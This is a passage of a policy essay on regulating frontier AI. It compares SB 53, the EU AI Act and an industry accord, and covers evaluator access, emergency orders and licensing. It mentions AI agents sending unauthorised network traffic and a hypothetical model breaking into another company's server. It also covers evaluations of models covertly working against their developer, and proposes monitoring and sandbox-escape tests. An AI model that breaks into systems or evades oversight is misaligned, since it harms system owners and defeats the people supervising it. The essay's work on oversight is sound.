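SB 53 regulates models that a company uses only internally more strictly than Anthropic's proposal does. It requires large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. Anthropic's proposal requires the risk report to cover an internal model only if the model is "substantially riskier" than those on sale, and the developer makes the initial judgement. But under SB 53, a company can cover internal use without committing to anything definite. Calvin argues, for example, that the framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its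 Responsible Scaling Policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

The EU's AI Act mostly covers models that a company places on the European market, so a model that only the company's staff use usually falls outside it. This limit made more sense when an unreleased model could do little harm.

### The rules applied to an invented developer

Suppose a Californian company called Tarn has two models. It sells Tarn 1, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, in the United States and Europe. Tarn 2 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The company's engineers use it to write code and run experiments, and the company has no plans to sell it. Tarn earned $300 million last year and spent $1.4 billion on AI research. It has not signed the White House accord.

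Anthropic's rules would cover Tarn because of its research spending. Tarn would have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had followed it, and issue risk reports every six months. The reports would have to cover Tarn 2 if it was substantially riskier than Tarn 1, which seems likely for a model with almost four times the compute. Tarn would also need an independent evaluator and a security programme. It would publish a system card for Tarn 1, but not for Tarn 2.

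Under SB 53, Tarn 1 is too small to count as a frontier model. Tarn 2 is large enough to make Tarn a frontier developer, even though nobody outside the company can use it, but Tarn's revenue is too low for the main duties to apply. Tarn therefore doesn't need a safety framework or summaries of internal risks. It must report critical incidents involving Tarn 2 and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

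In Europe the position is almost the reverse. Tarn must notify the Commission about Tarn 1, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report serious incidents, whatever the company earns. Tarn 2 is mostly outside the Act. The accord requires nothing of Tarn. If the company signed, it would have to decide for itself whether either model was "frontier".

If Tarn's revenue doubled to $600 million, SB 53 would require a safety framework and regular summaries about Tarn 2 from the following year, although neither model had become more dangerous. If Tarn had instead trained Tarn 2 with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, SB 53 would not apply to the company at all.

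Suppose that Tarn 2 breaks into another company's server during a test, copies some files and injures nobody. SB 53 would probably not require a report, and neither would Anthropic's framework unless the model had also deceived Tarn in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's Act doesn't cover the model, and the accord has no reporting duty. Data protection law might apply if the files contained personal information. Otherwise Tarn could comply with all four texts and tell no public authority what had happened.

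### Independent evaluators and their pay

Evaluators began working inside two leading developers in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started with what it called employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and connected them to the accord's requirement for independent assessment.

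| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four agreed claims, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Redactions, and restrictions on using what staff say |
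| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | At first, only that run | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the inner workings of models | "Deep access", undefined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |

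Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, and Transluce accepts none for its pilot. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR receives free access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both the access and the tokens.

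Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That work may be very useful, but Goodfire would struggle to pass a strict test of independence if its client might one day buy it.

Donations probably won't pay for all the checks a law would require. Evaluators can accept fees and remain independent if the developer can't stop the money. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from each of four developers. A harsh report could cost it a quarter of its income. If the same $20 million came from a fund that every developer had to pay into, the report wouldn't reduce its income. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding of this kind, along with waiting periods before an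 evaluator's staff can take a job at a developer.

### What evaluators can see

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's outside evaluators would have employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the Transluce team's access is not comparable. The team has six weeks at the company, and OpenAI must approve each team member and can refuse requests for more information. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

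Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). This is a serious gap because such messages may be the only record of whether staff raised a concern and how their managers responded. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on its list.

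OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, but thezvi notes that none of the four projects addresses whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Under a law like SB 53, which requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, this should be one of an evaluator's first checks.

METR's staff at Anthropic can see much more. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about the excluded subjects, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when it really matters. METR's other researchers can't see the embedded team's work.

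Evaluators also need time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in total on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. A duty to admit an evaluator should therefore specify the records, staff and minimum time that the developer must provide. It should also let a developer reject a member of the evaluator's team only for listed reasons, such as a security risk.

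### What evaluators can publish

Shortly before METR's arrangement with Anthropic became public, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have made concessions in the negotiations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, the biosecurity group SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the highest, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

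Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also agreed not to conceal data merely because they might be unfavourable. An outsider would have trouble checking that promise, because a company can usually find a security reason for withholding an embarrassing document.

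An earlier METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded team, shows how much redactions can matter. After about 11 weeks with internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

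Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says the company removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster.

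That argument is fair because helping rivals speed up would increase the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic's June framework says the public should be able to follow most of the reasoning behind a risk assessment, and here readers mostly have to trust METR. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the evaluator to send the agency an unredacted copy. Transluce's complete report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but leaves the secrets with the organisation that controls OpenAI.

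The law should also limit how long a developer can delay publication of evaluators' findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such delays are normal for security flaws, but without a limit a company could postpone an unwelcome report until the model was obsolete. Thirty days would probably be enough, with an extension only for a flaw that attackers could still exploit.

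### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with repeat business. It would work poorly at first, because few organisations can carry out these evaluations and METR already works with most of the leading developers.

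Using the same evaluator for every developer helps impartiality because it can ask each company the same questions, as METR did with four of them in the spring. But a mistake in its methods would then affect every assessment. A reasonable compromise would be to have one evaluator for all the developers and a second that the agency assigns to each.

### Rewriting a promise from the accord

The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The promise doesn't specify whose intentions count, how a company would know that it had failed, or what it should do next. A testable version might read as follows:

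1. This duty applies to every covered model that can run code or use a network, including during training, testing and internal use.
2. The developer must block the model from every outside system except those on a written list. It may add a system only if the system is open to the public for that use or its owner has agreed in writing.
3. The developer must monitor the model's commands and network connections while it runs, and keep complete logs for 12 months.
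4. If a model enters a system without permission, the developer must stop the run within one hour of discovering it or of having good reason to suspect it. It must tell the system's owner within 24 hours and the agency within 72 hours, whether or not anybody suffered harm.
5. Every six months an independent evaluator must try to get a model out of its test environment, examine a random sample of the logs, and publish how many unauthorised entries it found and how many the developer had already reported.

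Under this version, Tarn would have to report the break-in by Tarn 2. The evaluator could find a breach by comparing the logs with the reports, without deciding what anybody had intended. The clause about good reason to suspect resembles one in Anthropic's framework. It matters because developers would benefit from not looking if the duty began only on discovery.

The numbers are judgement calls. One hour may be too long for an agent that works at machine speed, and too short for a team to find which of several hundred runs is responsible. The written list would also slow some research, because many useful tasks involve browsing the open web, and a developer would need to decide in advance which parts a model could reach.

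The rewritten duty promises less than the accord in one respect, because it mostly requires precautions, monitoring and prompt reports, while the accord commits companies to a result. No developer can yet guarantee that a capable agent will never get into a system it shouldn't. If every break-in automatically counted as a violation, companies would have a strong reason to classify break-ins as something else. It seems better to penalise missing precautions and late reports, and let victims sue for the damage.

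## What must the state's duties and the decision procedure say?

If officials can respond to a report however they think necessary, a developer that must report a break-in within 72 hours has a reason to tell them as little as possible. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement. US aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An AI law could also waive the fine for a promptly reported incident, while leaving the agency free to deal with the danger.

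De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, and asks what would make the review more than official discretion. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out which models the review covers, how long it can last, who gets early access, how to contest a decision and what the public will learn.

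### Criteria, clocks and outcomes

The criteria can be public even if the tests are secret, as in nuclear security. De Mooy points out that US export rules published the encryption key lengths that triggered controls. An AI equivalent might cover any model that can break into a simulated company network without help in more than a stated share of attempts. Developers could build a similar network and estimate their model's success rate before they finished training. The Atlantic Council also wants the criteria to distinguish a flaw that a developer can patch from a national security emergency. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about this in June 2026.

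The June executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. But De Mooy notes that the delay of GPT-5.6 showed nobody had defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end. An official who can call a submission incomplete can postpone the first day indefinitely. The rules should therefore list what a developer must hand over, such as the model it intends to release, a version with reduced safeguards and its own test results. The agency could have two working days to name anything missing. The 30-day count would then pause only while the developer was late with a listed item.

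Congress has set deadlines for security reviews before. As Judge Immergut explains in *Renewable NW v. Hegseth*, a 2011 law gives the Defense Department 75 days for a preliminary review of whether an energy project would harm military operations. But companies sometimes help officials get around a deadline. In merger reviews, they often withdraw a filing and resubmit it because they would rather wait than face a lawsuit. An AI developer that depends on the government's goodwill would find it hard to refuse a similar request for more time, so the agency should have to publish every extension, including those the developer agreed to.

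De Mooy would limit the agency to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Each would need written reasons. Limited deployment also needs rules on who gets access. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* cites a report that officials were to approve GPT-5.6's first users customer by customer, and De Mooy says the government has published no criteria for the roughly 100 organisations with early access to frontier models. A bank with early access can fix weaknesses in its systems before a rival bank knows about its own. Any organisation should be able to apply and be judged on what it does (running a power grid, for example) and how well it would protect the model.

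### When time runs out

If the review period ends without a decision, De Mooy would let the developer release the model. The alternative is to keep the model off the market until the agency approves it, as with new drugs. Suppose another month of review would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and would have a 50% chance of preventing a $100 billion catastrophe if the model was going to cause one. The extra month is then worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1% (0.5 × 1% × $100 billion = $500 million). The chance is probably well below that for most new models, but it might not be for a model that has just taken over a simulated power grid in a test.

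The default also affects how officials behave. If silence counts as refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing, without giving the developer any reasons to contest. They can also favour a company by leaving its competitor's application until last. If silence counts as approval, an agency with too few testers will let through models it hasn't examined, which was Khan's objection to OpenAI's proposal.

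Release seems the better default, except for models that have already failed a published test. For those, the agency could take one 14-day extension, with written reasons, and would then have to ask a court to block the release. Similarly, under US merger law, companies may generally go ahead once the waiting period ends unless the government obtains a court order. People who think the next few models could be catastrophic will want the opposite default, which would be better if they are right about the odds.

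### Reasons, secret evidence and equal treatment

A developer can't contest a decision it doesn't understand. De Mooy wants each decision to come with the evidence, the reasoning, the standard applied and a way to get the restriction lifted. De Mooy also wants the developer to be able to appeal to another authority. A court would be more independent than another department, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary but not a judge.

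Classified evidence makes a fair appeal harder. British courts sometimes use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person affected, but generally can't discuss it with that person. This would work badly for AI, because a lawyer can't easily judge whether a way around a model's safeguards is serious, while the developer's engineers can. Officials usually need to protect how they learned about the technique, but have little reason to hide the technique itself from the developer, which needs it to fix the model. The law could require officials to give the technique and the test results to cleared engineers immediately, and let a judge see the rest in private. If the evidence concerned an enemy's plan to use the model, the developer might have to rely on the judge alone.

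Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that no developer gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' risks. To make this enforceable, the law could require that when the agency restricts a model because of something the model can do, it run the same test on comparable models and then either restrict those too or explain the difference in writing.

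De Mooy also wants annual statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. These would clearly improve on the present, since the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. But they wouldn't reveal much about favouritism. If five developers submit three models each and one company's reviews take twice as long, its models may be riskier, and 15 cases are too few to tell. The written reasons would be better evidence. If the agency repeatedly failed to report, De Mooy would have its authority expire or require Congress to renew it.

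### Emergency orders

A state can wait for evidence when it reviews an AI system before release, but it may not be able to in an emergency. Two US House of Representatives bills and two sets of proposals deal with this differently. The bills are the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | Atlantic Council | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
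|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | Broad, ongoing harm, in a written finding | One of four listed violations | Imminent catastrophic risk | That a serious incident has occurred |
| Who decides | Commerce, after a written CAISI finding | A court, under one option | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary |
| Notice to Congress | Within 48 hours | Not specified | Within 3 days | A report, with no deadline |
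| When the order ends | After 30 days, unless new evidence justifies renewal | After a set period, unless a court upholds it | After 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No expiry date |
| Review by a court | Not specified | Expedited | Mostly only after a final order | On a petition within 60 days |

The proposals differ most on when officials may act. The Atlantic Council's standard of "ongoing" harm would stop officials from acting on a dangerous weakness that nobody had exploited yet. The AI Kill Switch Act would too, because it requires an incident first. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

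Anthropic's option of "cabined discretion" would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It could act only if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make it hard for officials to invent a danger, but it would give evaluators great power, and few organisations can do the evaluations. Letting CAISI's own tests count as evidence would help.

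The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Officials must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, they must explain why in writing. An order must state the conditions for ending it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of justifying it.

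However, the secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the developer is appealing to the official who issued the order. Until the secretary makes a provisional order final, courts can hear only claims that the emergency power or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A claim that officials used a valid power to punish a critic, which is roughly what Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, might not qualify. The secretary must publish final orders, but a provisional order that lapsed could remain secret.

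It seems better to let officials act first and require a judge's approval soon afterwards. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days. An emergency order on a model could have the same limit. Judges know little about AI and tend to defer to security officials, so their review would not guarantee a correct decision. But officials would have to produce evidence and explain any difference in treatment while the order still mattered.

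The order should also name the legal power behind it. The National Emergencies Act already requires presidents to do this, to notify Congress and to publish their proclamations, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The same analysis finds few other limits in the act, so a duty to notify Congress is a weak safeguard by itself.

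### The June suspension, day by day

Suppose the law had allowed an emergency order only for an imminent risk above a published threshold, required the narrowest order that would work, and ended the order after 14 days unless a judge upheld it. The table applies these rules to the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the procedure would require |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | Anthropic received a letter without reasons and disconnected every user | Officials describe the weakness in writing and give Anthropic a few hours to respond, or record why they can't wait. Any order states its legal basis, evidence and conditions for lifting |
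| Sunday 14 June | The models stayed offline, with no published finding | Congress receives the finding, and the public gets a summary that omits the technique |
| Monday 15 June | The models stayed offline | CAISI reports whether it can reproduce the weakness, and whether GPT-5.5 and other models can do the same things |
| Thursday 18 June | The models stayed offline | A judge hears both sides, with Anthropic's cleared engineers present |
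| Monday 22 June | The models stayed offline | The judge upholds, narrows or ends the order |
| Friday 26 June | The commerce secretary let some partners use Mythos 5 | The order lapses if no judge has upheld it |
| Tuesday 30 June | The secretary withdrew the controls after private talks | An order that a judge had upheld continues until Anthropic meets its published conditions, or for 30 days at most without new evidence |

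Officials might not have issued the order under the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, because they would have had to find that the weakness could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws. Officials may have had better evidence, which they would have had to put in writing.

If they had issued an order, it could have been narrower than the actual letter, which ended up disconnecting everyone. An order to block help with hacking would have affected far fewer people, provided Anthropic could still recognise such requests. The weakness may have made that impossible, since it got around the safeguards meant to recognise them. Suspending the whole model might then have been the only safe option for the first few days.

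CAISI's comparison on 15 June would probably have made the greatest difference. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the government would have had to restrict OpenAI as well, lift the order or explain why it treated the two companies differently. If it couldn't, Anthropic's main public objection would have been refuted within three days.

The suspension might not have been much shorter, because Anthropic could still have needed two weeks to fix the problem. A time limit alone would have changed nothing, because the suspension lasted 19 days, less than the Atlantic Council's limit of 30 days or the FRONTIER Act's limit of 45.

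### An outside supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a procedure that could start without a new law. Each developer would sign a contract giving an outside supervisor, working inside the company, the power to halt certain actions. These might include starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The participating developers would pay the supervisor from a shared fund. A concern would go first to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

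The contract would have to say what evidence justifies a stop and how long the stop lasts. Only the independent body could extend a short emergency stop, and the developer would have a fast appeal. The supervisor would also record decisions not to act, because regulators often have powers they never use. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a stake in the subject, as three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

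The proposal could work faster than a government order because the supervisor would already know the company. But access and authority are not enough, because a supervisor might not recognise a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

A contract is also weakest when the developer most wants to escape it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company told to stop work it has spent years on could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers require supervision as a condition of doing business, and conclude that lasting oversight needs a statute. To avoid penalising the first company to sign, the stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of developers had joined. The stops would then be a joint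 restriction among competitors, which raises the same antitrust problem as other proposals to slow development. The proposal also depends on an independent body that doesn't exist yet.

### When the state is a customer or an investor

In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi writes that Google DeepMind signed a Pentagon contract whose vague wording left the Pentagon with all the leverage, although 600 employees had urged the company not to give in. If the government also reviewed Google's models, the company could reasonably wonder whether a dispute over the contract would delay a release.

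Government shareholdings create a different temptation. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the government owned 5% of it, a restriction that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost taxpayers $5 billion on paper. Restricting a competitor might make them money. This could influence even honest officials, particularly if the Treasury is counting on proceeds from the shares.

The agency that reviews models should therefore not buy them, hold shares in their developers or report to an official who does either. Under this rule, a commerce secretary who also promotes AI exports could not oversee both testing and emergency orders. Procurement officials could still give evidence about a model, but only on the record.

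Personal interests need a separate rule. Federal law makes it a crime for most officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, but it doesn't apply to the president or vice president. Congress could require the agency to log every White House contact about a pending review and publish the log when the review ends. The same rule should cover informal requests to a developer. SAN reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' approval before even a limited launch of GPT-5.6. A developer that agrees to such a request has no formal decision to appeal, so publishing the request may be the only check.

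### Can a state bind itself?

A developer may doubt that the government will keep to any procedure. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones, partly by promising that they could count an accounting asset towards their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left many of the banks with too little capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The leading opinion read the contracts as promises to pay if a change in the law prevented the government from honouring them, not as promises never to change the law. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, won about $381 million after litigation that lasted until 2004.

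Older doctrines limit such promises further. A government generally can't contract away its basic power to protect public safety, and courts won't find that it has limited its powers unless the contract says so unmistakably. The official who made the promise must also have had the authority to make it. A promise by CAISI never to restrict Anthropic's models would therefore probably be unenforceable. A promise to pay compensation for a suspension that ignored the agreed procedure might be enforceable if Congress had authorised it. Promising compensation for every suspension would be unwise, because the cost would make officials hesitate to suspend a dangerous model.

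Statutes and regulations offer better protection than contracts. An agency must follow its own regulations until it repeals them, which normally requires it to take public comment and give reasons. A statute binds the president until Congress changes it, though one Congress can't stop a later one from doing so. The Atlantic Council accepts that a statute can't prevent a future administration from behaving differently, but a statute would give courts a clear standard to enforce.

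The FRONTIER Act tries to stop the government from bypassing the act's procedure. Any federal action to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable unless it followed that procedure, even if the president ordered it, and the developer could sue. But the clause applies only if catastrophic risk is the government's stated or proven reason. An official could cite export policy instead, or give no reason, as in June. Congress should apply the clause to any order that takes a model away from the public, whatever the reason.

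A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee would let an administration end certain infrastructure certifications only after a material change in circumstances, and a change in the president's policies or priorities would not count. The administration would have to wait 180 days, and a court could review the decision. An AI law could protect a completed review from changes of government in the same way, with an exception for new evidence of danger.

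The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override restrictions. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can do this only by passing a law, which the president could veto. Court orders are more practical but depend on officials obeying them. thezvi expects the government to work around, override or ignore court rulings on AI that it finds unacceptable enough. This may be too pessimistic, but no drafting can entirely remove the risk of disobedience.

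### Licences and free speech

The US Constitution may also limit licensing laws. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the student Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption program without a licence. A federal judge held that computer code was speech. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that it could rehear the case. It never completed the rehearing because the government had loosened the rules.

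Courts could treat model weights differently from code that people read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly work as instructions for machines. A more cautious article in the legal publication Lawfare warns that legislators risk losing in court if they aren't precise about which part of an AI system they regulate. If a judge decided that a rule targeted the content of a model's answers, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing biological attacks would probably count as a compelling interest, but a broad ban might not be narrowly tailored.

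Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) think a licensing scheme could be upheld even if the First Amendment applies. They derive four safeguards from earlier cases: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusing a license. A good procedure would include all four even if the First Amendment did not apply. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building these protections into any licensing regime without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech.

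The June order did not obviously have any of the four. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) argued that the order worked as a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it happens. No court has ruled on this. The FRONTIER Act might also be vulnerable, because a developer could have to wait more than a month for a court to consider most objections.

Mark and Scher add that Congress must grant any general licensing power explicitly, since courts now expect clear authority for rules of great economic importance. They doubt that the Defense Production Act would be enough, because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict products. Developers can challenge even a duty to disclose, as xAI is doing with a California law that requires them to describe their training data. Lawfare reports that a judge refused to block the law in March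 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

### Several governments

A large developer may owe an incident report to the European Commission, California and New York while it negotiates with the US federal government. These governments could agree on one form and still set their own deadlines. They could also share test results to avoid repeating work. But they should make their decisions separately. In 2019, China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, and the EU did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

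Conner lists several open questions about the unpublished US framework, including whether developers may show a model to foreign officials. If the framework forbids this, a developer might have to choose between cooperating with Washington and giving the British institute early access. A US statute should name the foreign bodies that may test a model and set security conditions for them. It should also require officials to warn those governments when an emergency order will disconnect their hospitals, banks or armed forces.

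Conflicting orders are harder to resolve. The Commission might require a developer to withdraw a model that the Pentagon relies on, or demand information that Washington has classified. Each government can enforce its own law in its own territory, so the developer could withdraw the model in Europe and keep it in the United States. Splitting compliance by territory wouldn't work for classified information, and a developer shouldn't face a European fine for obeying an American secrecy order. The governments would have to agree in advance which of their officials would exchange classified information directly.

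### Amendment, expiry and exit

The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its coverage thresholds at least every two years. Changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. This is fair to developers but slow, because a company might release several models in that time. Anthropic's proposed annual review seems more realistic. For urgent changes, the agency could issue a temporary rule that applied immediately to every covered developer and expired after 180 days unless the agency confirmed it through the normal process. The rule should not name a company, since officials could otherwise use it to avoid the limits on emergency orders.

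A developer can leave a statutory scheme only by ceasing to meet its criteria, and it should remain responsible for models it has already released. Testing agreements need exit terms. Either side might give 90 days' notice, but neither should be able to leave during a review, when a developer may want to avoid a bad result or an agency may want to pressure the developer. After an agreement ends, the agency should delete its copies of the model and should still have a duty to protect the developer's secrets.

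If Congress let the whole scheme expire while a model was still dangerous, emergency orders should not end immediately. They could remain in force for up to 30 days, with the same right to go to court, to give Congress time to act.
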